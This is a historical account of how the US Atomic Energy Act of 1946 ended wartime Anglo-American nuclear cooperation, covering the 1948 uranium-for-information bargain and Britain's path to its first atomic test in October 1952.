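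The Atomic Energy Commission could remove information from the "restricted data" category only by deciding that publishing it would not harm American defence. This test suited a partnership poorly, because the Quebec Agreement had depended on sharing information with British scientists that both governments kept from everyone else. If the commission thought a drawing of a diffusion plant too dangerous to publish, the definition did not allow it to exempt the drawing for Britain alone.

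Congress also prohibited any "exchange of information with other nations" about industrial uses of atomic energy until it declared, by a joint resolution of both houses, that effective international safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy existed. Truman therefore could not reopen the exchange on his own authority, as Roosevelt had done in July 1943.

This condition came partly from Attlee, as it echoed the public declaration he had made with Truman and Mackenzie King in November 1945. Congress repeated it almost word for word among the purposes of the Act, but without the exception that Attlee said the three leaders had privately made for themselves.

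The ban on exchange mentioned only industrial purposes. For weapons, the obstacle was the criminal law.

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it |
| Disclosing it with intent to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | 20 years and $20,000 |
| Disclosing it with reason to believe that a foreign nation would gain an advantage | 10 years and $10,000 |
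| Exporting fissionable material, or helping to produce it abroad | 5 years and $10,000, or 20 years and $20,000 if done to benefit a foreign nation |

The phrase "any foreign nation" covered allies as well as enemies. An American engineer who explained the Hanford reactors to a British colleague, knowing that Britain planned to build its own, could hardly deny having reason to believe that Britain would benefit. The colleague could also face up to 20 years in prison for acquiring restricted data to benefit a foreign nation. A friendly motive ruled out the death penalty but was no defence. Only the Attorney General could order a prosecution, which gave some protection to officials acting on government policy, though few would have wanted to rely on it.

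The Act also barred the commission from supplying fissionable material to any foreign government, but allowed it to buy both fissionable material and uranium ore abroad.

The Act therefore closed off Britain's access to knowledge and to the product, but it did not affect the third thing Britain had wanted, a say over the use of nuclear weapons. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, points out that the Act gave the president power over the manufacture and custody of these weapons but contained no rule about using them. For this reason, Britain's right of consent survived the Act.

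### Why the Quebec Agreement could not override the Act

Section 8 allowed an "international arrangement" to override the commission's duties under the Act, but only if the arrangement was made after the Act became law. It defined the term as a treaty approved by the Senate or an international agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress".

The Quebec Agreement met none of the McMahon Act's conditions. Roosevelt had never sent it to the Senate, Congress had not approved it, and it predated the Act by three years. The Hyde Park aide-mémoire and the November 1945 memorandum failed for the same reasons. Even if Congress had approved the Quebec text in 1947, a lawyer could have objected that Roosevelt and Churchill had made the arrangement in 1943. Britain needed either a new agreement that Congress would approve or an amendment to the Act.

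Even without section 8, a later statute would have overridden an executive agreement if the two conflicted. But American courts generally try to read a statute so that it does not break the country's international commitments, and without section 8 a sympathetic official might have argued that Congress had not meant to disturb existing ones. One of the Act's stated purposes gave this argument some support by calling for administration "consistent with" the international arrangements of the United States, but section 8's definition of such arrangements left the argument very weak.

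When they wrote section 8, the senators were more likely thinking of the United Nations than trying to end the Quebec Agreement. If the great powers agreed on international control, the treaty would have to override domestic rules on plants and information, and the Senate would want to approve it first. But officials who knew about the wartime agreements could have worked out what the clause would do to those agreements.

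### From a liberal bill to a strict one

The fight in Congress was mainly about the military's role. The War Department's lawyers drafted the first bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in early October 1945. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the lawyers relied largely on a draft by Bush and Conant, who served on a committee Stimson had set up to recommend legislation. Bush, Conant and Stimson had held the American seats on the Combined Policy Committee, so they knew the Quebec Agreement well.

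Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge attacked the May-Johnson bill for giving the military too much control and for punishing breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. They set up organisations and appealed to the public, and the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes general support for their campaign. They wanted more openness with all countries, whereas Attlee was asking for a privileged exchange between three governments. The campaigners had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, so they had no reason to argue for it.

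Truman dropped the May-Johnson bill before the end of the year. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced his own bill on 20 December. *Liminal 1946* (2013) describes him as a newcomer who saw a chance to make the subject his own, and his bill as something the scientists might have written.

McMahon's original bill divided information into two classes, promising "free dissemination" of basic scientific information and "maximum liberality" with related technical information, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Basic information included theory and "all results capable of accomplishment", but not the processes used to achieve them. An American scientist could thus have published that a plant had separated uranium to a certain purity, but the commission would have controlled the design of the plant's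 pumps and barriers.

Britain mostly wanted the pumps and barriers. Even the liberal bill would not have entitled Attlee to plant designs, though it would have left the commission freer to share information and kept ordinary physics open. The later changes hurt Britain, but perhaps less than one might think from comparing the two texts.

Groves objected to the bill's weak security and to civilian custody of the weapons, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The senators were closer to Groves on secrecy than the bill implied. After the committee had been arguing for five months, TIME's *The Congress* reported that the senators agreed on keeping the secret, even though scientists insisted there was none to keep. They disagreed about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

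The committee also found it hard to separate basic from technical information, the problem that plutonium chemistry had raised at Montreal, so it chose to control nearly everything. The senators also worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave atomic information too little protection. The section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information", and the committee added the death penalty. The scientists got the civilian commission they wanted, but the earlier bill they had helped to defeat carried a maximum sentence of only ten years.

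The Senate passed the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 1 June 1946. Six days later, Attlee sent Truman a long telegram setting out Britain's claims. Helen Gahagan Douglas, the bill's sponsor in the House, had to defend even the stricter information section against the complaint that it would give away the secret of the bomb. The House passed its version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, the two houses agreed on a compromise on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. It took effect at the start of 1947.

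### Gouzenko and Nunn May

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with documents about Soviet spying in Canada. His defection and the arrest of 22 people became public in mid-February 1946, during the Senate hearings. McMahon called a closed session and summoned Groves, Byrnes and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents.

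Nunn May had worked at the Montreal laboratory, the part of the partnership that Groves had tried hardest to keep away from American plants. A British court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. Groves could use his case to argue against sharing, because it suggested that information given to Britain might reach Moscow through people whom American officials had not chosen and could not supervise.

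The scandal's effect on the bill is harder to judge. The strict information section came after the news, and *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* treats the spying as one of the influences on Congress. But it also says the news reinforced worries that senators already had, and the condition about safeguards dates from the declaration of November 1945, three months before the scandal broke. The senators would probably have tightened the bill anyway, though perhaps not so far.

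The spies were working for the Soviet Union, the argument in Congress was about the army, and the Act applied to all foreign countries, so the scandal does not show that Congress was aiming at Britain either. The British later conflated these events. The record of Anglo-American talks held by the National Security Archive (1962) includes an account of the partnership's history that moves from wartime cooperation to "incidents of spies in Great Britain and the McMahon Act". Of the famous British cases, only Nunn May's came before the Act, and Fuchs was not exposed until 1950.

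Britain's exclusion, then, seems to have been incidental to Congress's aims. The general rule hurt Britain far more than other countries because only Britain and Canada had an official exchange to lose. The Soviet Union, which worried the senators most, had never lawfully received American atomic secrets.

### What Congress knew

Churchill argued that Congress had passed the Act because nobody had told it about the Quebec Agreement. He based this on a conversation with McMahon, which he told the Commons took place at the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952 (Hansard, 1954). According to Churchill, when he showed McMahon the text, McMahon said at once, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no McMahon Act."

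The only evidence for these words is Churchill's recollection two years later, when McMahon was dead and Churchill was defending himself against Labour. Churchill also read out a public statement by McMahon, which is better evidence and more cautious. McMahon acknowledged in it that Britain had contributed heavily to the wartime project. "Due to a series of unfortunate circumstances", he said, his committee had not learned the nature of the agreements behind that contribution when it framed the law, and Congress might now rethink the whole matter. This supports the claim that the senators did not know what had been agreed, but McMahon did not say that they would otherwise have dropped the bill.

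Churchill seems to have misdated the statement as well. He told the Commons that McMahon had made it when Britain tested its first bomb in Australia, in October 1952. But McMahon had died that July, and in the passage Churchill quoted, the British explosion was still to come.

The senators did not know of the promises, but they knew that Britain had helped, and any who cared about its position knew enough to ask about it. Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to work on a chain reaction, told McMahon's committee in December 1945 that excessive secrecy had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could make a bomb from uranium-235. He said they were lucky that British scientists were not restricted in this way and passed on their conclusions in 1941. Truman had also spoken publicly of an "equal partnership".

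Some senators may have known that the governments were negotiating a new agreement. Byrnes said that Truman had consulted the Senate's atomic energy committee about the drafts of early 1946. But Byrnes was speaking from hearsay, and McMahon's public statement suggests that the senators were told nothing about the wartime terms.

McMahon's reported surprise in 1952 is also rather odd. The joint committee of Congress, on which he served, had heard an oral summary of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947. He may have missed the meeting, or been struck by seeing Roosevelt's signature on the document. He may also have been being polite to his host. He was unsentimental about Britain. In a memorandum to Truman a month before Churchill's visit, he had wanted to press Britain to contribute to a European army.

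The reaction of other senators in 1947 is the best reason to doubt that disclosure would have saved the exchange. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper, who were disturbed to learn of the British veto, had both sat on McMahon's committee the year before. They might have reacted the same way if Truman had shown them the text in the spring of 1946. Congress would still have needed a law to run the American plants, and it would have debated the exchange and the veto together, with the spy scandal in the newspapers.

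Still, McMahon might have given Britain a narrower exception if anyone had told him about the Quebec Agreement. He could have let existing partners keep exchanging what they already shared, or widened section 8 to include wartime agreements that Congress had reviewed.

### Who should have told them

Churchill blamed Attlee for not confronting the Americans with the agreement before the Act passed. Attlee replied that he could hardly have written to a Senate committee himself, and asked how he was to know that Truman's government had not informed its own supporters about a bill that affected an agreement with Britain.

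On this point Attlee had the stronger argument. Sending secret papers to American senators would have broken the agreement's rule on disclosure and offended the president he was trying to persuade. Churchill was also poorly placed to complain, since he had not told most of his War Cabinet what he had signed. But Attlee was too kind to Truman when he told the Commons that the American administration had been "fully prepared" to carry out its agreements until the Senate stopped it. In April 1946, more than three months before the Act, Truman had told Attlee that the United States was under no obligation to help with British plants.

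The responsibility lay mainly with American officials, who had plenty of chances to raise the Quebec Agreement with Congress. Byrnes and Groves knew about it, and both appeared before McMahon's committee in closed session. Secrecy was not much of an excuse, because they were already telling the senators about an active spy case. Truman could have asked for an exception while the bill moved through Congress, or explained the problem privately to McMahon.

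The officials could have kept silent without plotting against Britain. Disclosing another of Roosevelt's secret promises might have wrecked the bill and embarrassed Truman, who wanted civilian control and by the summer was close to getting it. Groves may have had a further motive, since the bill's information section gave him the limits on exchange that he had failed to write into the November 1945 memorandum. Officials who thought the wartime promises did not require them to share plant designs also had little reason to fight a bill that would forbid it.

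American officials had already stopped most of the exchange when the war ended, so the Act cut off much less information than the word "exclusion" suggests. Its larger effect was that only Congress could now change the policy. Until August 1946, Britain could hope that Truman would overrule his officials, as Roosevelt had done. Afterwards it had to persuade Congress, where Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law, did not know what Britain had been promised.

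Correspondence held by the University of Toronto Libraries shows that Churchill continued to act on his belief that Washington had not understood how close the wartime partnership had been. According to *December 1953-January 1954*, part of an exhibition on these papers, Cherwell explained that a planned history of atomic cooperation was meant to persuade Congress to relax the Act. Canadian officials were concerned that Churchill described the partnership as purely Anglo-American.

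### The Act at work

Accounts of the break often mention British scientists in America who were refused access to papers they had written. These accounts could be true, because the Act defined restricted data by a document's subject, regardless of its author. A British physicist's report on implosion in the Los Alamos files was restricted data, and returning it so that Britain could use it might have been a crime.

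The act at first left a little room for discretion. Before anyone could see restricted data, the FBI normally had to investigate them and the commission had to clear them. While these investigations were under way, the commission could admit people whom the Manhattan Project had already cleared, and this rule was not limited to Americans. An official might have used it to let a British colleague finish a piece of work, but refusal was safer because the penalties for benefiting a foreign nation still applied.

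In early February 1947, a few days after meeting the new commissioners, Makins gave Acheson more detail. British and Canadian engineers had run into twelve or fourteen specific problems, mostly at Chalk River, and wanted to know how the Americans had solved them. Makins did not think these would stop the work in the long run, but any one of them might delay an operation by six months or more. He admitted that most were matters of know-how rather than basic science, a distinction the Americans had been using since 1945 to limit what they shared.

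The Act also affected unclassified research, such as the development of cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, at the University of California. The university was also doing secret work, and American officials thought it safest to keep the British out of both. The Act did not require this, and Congress had instructed the commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" in science. But such caution was predictable, because the Act set prison terms for disclosing too much and none for withholding information.

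Makins would have liked each country to send people to see everything the other was doing, but he conceded that the Act did not permit it. He tried to get round the Act by suggesting that the Americans hand over what they had known before August 1946. Acheson refused, and the text of the Act supports his refusal. Restricted data meant "all data" on the listed subjects, with no exception for older discoveries, and Congress had transferred the Manhattan Project's existing technical information to the commission. The Act was a criminal law, and it applied even if the Americans had broken an earlier promise.

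Makins's proposal on weapons was cleverer. The American and British armed forces already shared information on other military subjects and, to some extent, on the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. Makins wanted to extend this exchange to the construction, dropping and detonation of atomic bombs, where he thought Britain already knew as much as the United States. The Act expressly banned exchange only on industrial uses, so there was at least room to argue that it allowed exchange on weapons. When Acheson asked whether the arrangement might also cover the production of bomb materials, Makins agreed that it might. Acheson saw that this would bring plutonium and uranium plants back into the exchange under a military label, and he warned of trouble at home and abroad if it became public.

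The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, and its general manager, Carroll Wilson, had told Makins that they might ask Congress to amend the law from time to time for domestic reasons, and that these amendments might also allow closer cooperation. Congress made a limited exception for sharing restricted data with other nations in *Public Law 235* (1951) and larger ones in 1954 and 1958. The general ban remained, and a version of it is still in the U.S. Code (*42 USC 2161*).

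Makins told Acheson that the difficulty in London was largely psychological. People there believed the Americans would cooperate on raw materials, where the United States benefited, but not where Britain would benefit. Makins said he did not share this view. Acheson then brought up ending the wartime agreements, and Makins asked whether he meant to abolish the Combined Policy Committee and the Combined Development Trust. Acheson said those two could stay.

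## Uranium as a bargaining counter, 1946–1949

Acheson had a practical reason to keep the Combined Development Trust, which bought uranium ore, and the Combined Policy Committee, which allocated it. The American plants needed more ore than North America could supply. Britain's share gave it leverage because the United States could not soon replace that ore. This leverage would be weaker if withholding the ore also hurt Britain, and it would end once Britain handed the ore over.

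### How Britain came to have the ore

Roosevelt and Churchill created the Trust on 13 June 1944. According to a note to a memorandum by Lilienthal, its main purpose was to secure uranium and thorium outside the United States, Britain, the Dominions, India and Burma. The most important source was the Belgian Congo. Under an agreement with Belgium that year, published by the State Department, the Trust was to buy Congo ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, or some 1,560 tonnes.

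The Trust concluded in 1945 that its group of countries controlled 97 per cent of uranium output from existing producers. South Africa had 60 per cent of the large, lower-grade deposits that might soon be worth mining. It was a Dominion, so it lay outside the Trust's territory, and Britain could expect more influence there than the United States.

During the war Britain let the Americans have nearly all the ore. On 4 July 1945, at the meeting where Wilson gave Britain's agreement to the bombing of Japan, the Combined Policy Committee confirmed that the United States would receive all the Trust's uranium while the war lasted. The British members pointed out that this left Britain with no reserve. The committee agreed only that the Trust would hold any ore the Americans did not need for weapons against the common enemy.

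Early in 1946 the British argued that this rule had ended with the war. In the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, they proposed that the United States take half the ore and Britain and Canada the other half, because each side was paying half the Trust's costs. The split would be backdated to Japan's defeat. In July the governments settled on an interim arrangement that divided new ore equally between the United States and Britain but set no precedent for later years. A few weeks afterwards Truman signed the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to tell British engineers how the American plants used the ore.

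Britain had no large plants yet, so the ore piled up. Arneson wrote that British stocks grew "far in excess of current needs" while the American programme was short of ore. Lovett told Congress's joint committee that Britain had about 3,200 tons when talks began in December 1947. That is about twice the amount of oxide in the 1944 contract, so he was probably either counting the weight of the ore or including later purchases.

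### The American shortage

In September 1947 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission compared American uranium needs up to 1952 with the supply available outside the Soviet bloc. The totals looked reassuring, but they included Britain's stocks, its future share of Congo ore, and South African uranium that nobody had yet agreed to buy or found a way to extract from gold-mine waste. Hewlett and Duncan write that without the British ore, the American plants could run at only a fraction of their capacity.

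Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had learned in May that half the Congo ore was going to Britain, and they wanted Britain to give it up in return for financial help. George Kennan, who headed the State Department's planning staff, argued that if such a barter became known, the outcry might destroy both the aid programme and the chance of a uranium agreement. In September, Secretary of State George Marshall and his colleagues agreed to keep the two matters separate. According to the State Department minutes of 24 November, Lovett thought a barter probably would not work anyway, because no British government could surrender an asset of such political and military value for a sum that would barely affect its financial crisis.

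That November the Americans decided to reopen negotiations with Britain. Arneson lists five aims:

- to tidy up the wartime agreements;
- to get the stockpile out of Britain;
- to obtain a satisfactory share of Congo production;
- to limit storage in Britain to what current projects could use;
- to win British support in negotiations for South African uranium.

American officials found it harder to decide what to offer. The State Department's first draft proposed helping Britain and Canada with industrial atomic energy, and asking Congress to amend the McMahon Act to allow this. Lilienthal thought this offered too much. He had only recently got through his confirmation hearings and feared that reopening the Act would put civilian control at risk again.

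He and the commission's lawyer, Herbert Marks, suggested a way to avoid Congress. The Act told the commission to control restricted data to "assure the common defense and security", so an exchange might be lawful if the armed services judged that it would make the United States safer. This was a considerable stretch of a statute with such severe penalties. It also suited Britain badly, because officials could justify giving Britain information only by showing that the United States would benefit.

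Forrestal favoured an exchange for a different reason. He did not want atomic plants in Britain, which he thought too exposed to attack, and he hoped that American information would make the British less inclined to build them. According to Hewlett and Duncan, nobody at the meeting of 5 November raised the possibility that the British wanted the information in order to build those plants.

On 24 November the American members of the Combined Policy Committee adopted the commission's more cautious version, but changed it so that the negotiators could at least discuss information. The State Department agreed not to propose linking information to ore. Edmund Gullion, the committee's American secretary, had complained that the commission's draft gave the British no "particular incentive" to keep talking, let alone to disperse their stockpile.

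The Americans already had reason to think that Britain would settle for little. At a conference on declassification ten days earlier, they had informally asked the British and Canadian scientists what they wanted to know. The answers seemed moderate, and health and safety came up most often. Yet Lovett did not think Britain was in a weak position. He told Vandenberg and Hickenlooper on 26 November that Britain had influence in Belgium, which controlled the present supply, and in South Africa, which was likely to become the main source.

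### The bargaining of December 1947

Although American officials had decided not to trade aid for uranium, they made sure the British knew that Congress might. Lovett (1947), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, asked Marshall to see Bevin and explain that the talks were urgent because some members of Congress were concerned about uranium in connection with European recovery. Lovett gave the same reason when the Combined Policy Committee met on 10 December for the first time in ten months. According to the U.S. State Department minutes, he also said he hoped the talks would begin regular contact among the three governments and not be a "one-time affair".

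One group of experts took up information and another took up ore. The information group finished in two days. It proposed nine areas of cooperation:

- subjects in the three countries' proposed guide to declassification;
- health and safety;
- research uses of isotopes;
- basic properties of the elements;
- detection of distant nuclear explosions;
- basic properties of reactor materials;
- extraction chemistry;
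- the design of natural-uranium reactors that produce useful power;
- research experience with low-power reactors.

The list contained nothing on the design of bombs or of plants for separating uranium. It also left out reactors like those at Hanford, which made plutonium and threw away the heat, by specifying reactors whose power was "not wasted". Reactor materials and extraction chemistry were more promising for Britain, since a country building plutonium reactors would need to know about both. The full committee spent little time on the list on 15 December. Lovett and Lilienthal described it as only a beginning, to which the governments would add new areas as necessary.

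The talks on ore were much harder. The experts agreed that new production from 1948 to 1952 could not support both countries' programmes, even if the American plants ran at the lower of two planned levels. Accumulated stocks would cover much of the shortfall, and the largest idle stock was in Britain.

Kennan and Carroll Wilson, the commission's general manager, asked for all the ore produced in 1948 and 1949 and a good part of the British stockpile. They proposed that the two countries' reserves at the end of 1949 should last equally long. If American plants used ten tons for every ton used in Britain, the Americans would keep ten tons in reserve for every British ton.

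This put Britain at a disadvantage, though it sounded fair. Like the American rule of December 1942, it measured each country's claim by what it was already building or had firmly planned, and Britain's plants were only starting. The British estimate also left out a gaseous diffusion plant that Britain was planning.

Makins and Sir Gordon Munro, a minister at the British embassy, could not agree to this. They had authority to discuss only the ore produced in 1948 and some Congo ore set aside for Britain, and Lovett understood that the Cabinet had forbidden them to ship "a single pound" of the stockpile. The two men thought the calculations had become too complicated to explain by telegram, so they went home to consult. London then accepted the allocation.

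### What each side got

The Combined Policy Committee approved the arrangement on 7 January 1948. Gullion had suggested calling it a modus vivendi. The British and Canadians objected that diplomats mostly used the term for adversaries forced by circumstances to get along, but Gullion privately thought that description accurate.

Britain gave up its claim to any Congo ore for 1948 and 1949, including 250 tons already on the way to Britain. If this was not enough for the American plants, the United States could also draw on unprocessed, unallocated ore in Britain. Under limits Britain obtained, the Americans could claim only what they needed to run their plants at the lower level, and either side could ask for a review. The United States would also meet Canada's small needs with uranium metal.

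Britain also gave up the Quebec Agreement, including its right of consent to the bomb's use. This benefited Britain in one respect, because it ended the president's commercial veto under article four. The Combined Policy Committee survived, as did the Trust, which was renamed the Combined Development Agency.

In return, Britain was promised an exchange of information in nine areas. The three governments agreed to cooperate in whatever areas the committee chose, "insofar as this is permitted" by their laws. They fixed the ore allocation for two years but left officials bound by the McMahon Act to decide later what information to share. Lovett told the joint committee of Congress that the arrangement on information seemed heavily weighted in America's favour, since "we stand to learn more than we give."

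The exchange narrowed further on the day the committee approved it. Lewis Strauss, the commissioner most worried about sharing with Britain, did not want to give open-ended approval, so the commission recorded its understanding that the nine areas were only general fields. The Combined Policy Committee would have to approve each topic within them, and the American scientific advisers would have to consult the commission before agreeing to anything.

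### The exchange in practice

The exchange began well enough. In February 1948 British and American officials chose extraction chemistry, power reactors, health and safety, and low-power heavy-water reactors as the first subjects. Three American reactor experts arrived in Britain in late May and visited the new research establishment at Harwell, near Oxford, and the production headquarters at Risley. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948) record that on 7 July Lilienthal thanked the British for how much they had told these visitors, and Munro hoped the exchange would continue at "an accelerating tempo". Work on detecting distant explosions, for which the American military was responsible, had not started.

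The visit to Harwell soon caused trouble. The Americans returned impressed by British abilities and reported that the planned British reactors would mainly make plutonium. The plutonium plans should not have surprised anyone in Washington, since the British had told Gullion in March that they were developing atomic weapons, and Lovett said the American negotiators had assumed as much. But Strauss was alarmed. He argued that the exchange required each side to offer information of equal value, and asked what Britain could give in return for knowledge that would help it make plutonium for bombs.

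If the agreement had tied information to ore, supporters of exchange would have had an obvious answer to Strauss, since Britain was supplying the uranium that kept American plants running. Lovett did point out in July that Britain was keeping its side of the ore agreement. The commission approved exchange on reactor materials on 8 July, with Strauss dissenting.

James Fisk, the commission's director of research, then authorised the metallurgist Cyril Smith to discuss the "basic metallurgy of plutonium" at Harwell. Smith had helped prepare the metal for the American bomb, and plutonium metallurgy was one of the main gaps in what British scientists had learned at Los Alamos. Neither man had meant the discussion to cover weapons, but the same properties of plutonium matter in both reactors and bombs.

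Strauss saw the letter of authorisation on 12 August and alerted Hickenlooper, who went with Vandenberg to confront Forrestal at the Pentagon that day. Hickenlooper complained that the exchange had grown beyond recognition, and said he had thought Britain was developing industrial power. The commission's acting chairman tried for a day to reach Smith, who was touring the Lake District with his family, and got through on 13 August. Smith had not yet been to Harwell, so the most valuable subject on the British list remained closed to discussion.

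In September Britain asked to extend the exchange to weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no military case for it, and Lovett advised patience. Donald Carpenter, who represented Forrestal on atomic matters, told a British official that some Americans feared the information would reach Moscow. The official strongly objected, but the fear was justified. Klaus Fuchs, who had been in the British delegation at the declassification conference in November 1947, and Donald Maclean, a British secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, were both Soviet agents.

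Arneson wrote in 1953 that exchange in the nine areas was continuing but that the United States had been "more restrictive" than Britain would like, and he blamed the McMahon Act. The United States had consistently received most of the available ore, and British stocks had fallen to the level needed for current operations.

### Why the ore bought so little

Britain's need for American money must have influenced its ministers. They knew that Congress was about to vote on the Marshall Plan and that some members were asking about uranium. This may help explain why the Cabinet dropped its refusal to ship any ore, but not why Britain asked for so little information. American officials also feared Congress, because a failed negotiation could have damaged the Marshall Plan, on which their European policy depended. A firmer British negotiator might have used that fear as leverage.

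Lovett could not lawfully have handed over the design of Hanford for any amount of uranium, but the law was less fixed than it looked to the British. The State Department had been willing to ask Congress for an amendment, and dropped the idea mainly because the commission feared the debate. Britain could have offered ore for one year and made the next year's supply depend on a change in the law. Congress might well have refused, and the senators might have retaliated over aid, but Britain would still have had most of its stockpile.

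British officials relied on the Americans to interpret the agreement generously. They had some reason to, since Lovett spoke of a continuing relationship, Forrestal called the three countries partners, and Kennan privately wanted mutual confidence rather than a single deal. These men seem to have meant it, and Lovett defended the exchange against Strauss the following summer. But Strauss and Hickenlooper had made no such promises, and they had enough influence to obstruct the exchange. Roosevelt's promises had failed similarly when the officials who had to carry them out disagreed with him.

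New sources of ore had less effect on the outcome in 1948, because most of them came too late. South African uranium was still only hoped for, and in January 1949 American officials expected supplies to barely cover both countries' programmes, and only if a new process for recovering used uranium worked. But the prospect of more ore meant that Britain could not wait indefinitely for a better offer. If Britain helped the Americans obtain South African uranium, it would also make its own share less important to them.

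The most persuasive explanation for Britain's change of mind is that it could not carry out its threat without risking its own security. Lovett said the British gave way when the Americans told them that no part of the Western world could feel secure if American bomb production suffered. His account is that of a negotiator pleased with his success, but the argument was strong. Britain had no bomb and relied on American power to deter the Soviet Union, so every ton it withheld might have weakened its own protection. It also had more ore than it could then use. Churchill's plan for an independent project had the same weakness in 1943.

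Hewlett and Duncan blame the failure of the exchange mostly on divisions in Washington. They argue that wartime secrecy, hopes of international control and fear of Congress had confused the American position, and that the modus vivendi only appeared to settle these doubts. They call it a "fragile and untried craft" and consider the exchange almost in ruins after the Smith affair. Their book is the commission's official history, and it explains American disagreements better than the Cabinet's reasons for giving up the ore.

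When Kennan, Conant, Oppenheimer and several officials met at Princeton in January 1949, none of them wanted to continue the modus vivendi. Britain's agreement to let the Americans have all the Congo ore ran only to the end of that year, so the three governments would again be negotiating over uranium when they discussed combining their programmes. In March, Truman's advisers proposed that Britain and Canada together should need no more than 10 per cent of the available ore over the next five years.

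## Britain's own bomb and the return of access, 1947–1958

A bomb of its own promised Britain more lasting leverage than its uranium, which it could trade only once. If Britain could make the weapon anyway, the United States would protect very little by refusing to explain it, and Britain might make discoveries worth trading. It would also still have its designs after sharing them. But Britain had to build the bomb first, with very little money, while the Americans went on improving theirs.

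### The decision of January 1947

On 8 January 1947 Attlee and a small group of ministers agreed to develop an atomic bomb. Ministers had already approved a plant in December 1945 to make plutonium for fifteen bombs a year, at an estimated cost of £20 million. The Chiefs of Staff recommended nuclear weapons in July 1946, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) formally asked for a bomb on 9 August, eight days after Truman signed the McMahon Act. The British programme therefore began before the Act, which removed the main alternative to it.

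Attlee explained in his memoirs that the United States might have gone back to isolation. NATO did not yet exist, and he would not risk British security while waiting to see what the Americans would do. The Admiralty had estimated in September 1945 that an enemy could build 500 bombs in ten years of peace, and that a tenth of them would be enough to knock Britain out as a military base.

Bevin wanted a British bomb for a different reason. In October 1946 ministers were about to reject a gaseous diffusion plant because it would cost at least £30 million. Michael Perrin, an official who was present, recalled that Bevin arrived late and told them that no future Foreign Secretary should have to be talked to the way Byrnes had just talked to him. Perrin remembered him saying, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack flying on top of it."

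Attlee's argument was good in January 1947, but it weakened somewhat when the United States joined NATO in 1949, three years before Britain tested its first bomb. Bevin's argument did not depend on any particular threat, which may be why the programme continued with little debate. The government told Parliament about it only in May 1948, in an indirect answer to a question it had arranged. Lord Portal, the wartime head of the RAF, ran the project under the cover name High Explosive Research.

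### What British scientists knew, and what they lacked

Britain's wartime missions had left it with an odd mix of knowledge. *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Gowing, 1974), excerpted from the official history, describes the three men on whom the work depended. Penney, who designed the bomb, had been at Los Alamos. Cockcroft, who ran the research establishment at Harwell, came from the Canadian project. The engineer Christopher Hinton knew nothing about atomic energy when he was asked to build the plutonium factories.

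The gaps were largest where the Americans had refused to share during the war.

| Subject | What Britain had in 1946 | How it filled the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Several scientists who had worked on implosion at Los Alamos | Followed the Nagasaki bomb closely, with some changes |
| Production reactors | Experience of research reactors, but nothing from Hanford | Designed its own air-cooled reactors at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast |
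| Plutonium separation | Early work at the Montreal laboratory | Developed a new chemical process in Canada |
| Plutonium metallurgy | Very little | Worked it out at Harwell, starting with traces of the metal |
| Polonium, used to start the chain reaction | Almost nothing | Built a plant at Windscale that opened in June 1952 |

Scientists who had stayed in Britain wanted to make the bomb from uranium-235. Those who had worked in America argued for plutonium because a bomb needed less of it, even though they did not know how to produce or handle it on a large scale. Britain chose plutonium because it was cheaper, as it had been in the 1943 estimate for an independent British project.

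Robert Spence's chemistry team in Canada had to invent a way of separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Their only plutonium was in four rods that had come from an American reactor a year earlier. According to Gowing, they extracted 20 milligrams, about enough to cover a pinhead, and experiments on that scale produced the data for designing a factory. Hinton had reason to be nervous, because the liquid would flow continuously through linked stages behind a thick concrete wall. One wrong figure could stop the whole plant, and he believed radiation would make it impossible to send anyone in for repairs.

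By the summer of 1949 the pilot plant at Chalk River, which was supposed to test the process, was a year late. Hinton told Portal that the rush was forcing them to take quite abnormal risks, and Portal answered that even a million pounds spent on safety margins would be worth it. But Hinton needed evidence that the process worked more than he needed money. News of the first successful run arrived on the morning of a crisis meeting that June.

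The McMahon Act affected the reactors too. Hinton's engineers wanted to cool them with helium but used air instead, because most of the world's helium supply was American and the United States would not provide it for weapons work. They did get one valuable piece of help under the modus vivendi. Walter Zinn, one of the American reactor experts who visited in 1948, gave them information about the Wigner effect, in which neutrons knock the atoms in graphite out of place and make it swell. The British had already started machining the graphite blocks and had to change the layout.

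The British got no American help with plutonium metallurgy after Washington stopped Cyril Smith from discussing it. Their metallurgists chose to mix the plutonium with gallium, which keeps it in a form soft enough to shape, but for most of 1951 they did not have enough metal to be sure this would work. Harwell cast the first proper piece that December, from Canadian plutonium. Windscale's first piece, made in March 1952, was too impure for a bomb.

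### The test of 3 October 1952

Britain asked the Americans in November 1949 if it could use one of their test sites, and they put off replying. Penney looked in Canada, where a site near Churchill, Manitoba, seemed ideal except that the sea was too shallow for ships to come close to shore. This mattered because he wanted to study what would happen if an enemy smuggled a bomb into a harbour by ship. Australia offered the Monte Bello Islands, off its north-west coast, and on 3 October 1952 the British exploded their first bomb there inside the hull of an old frigate, HMS *Plym*. The explosion was equivalent to 20,000 to 25,000 tons of TNT.

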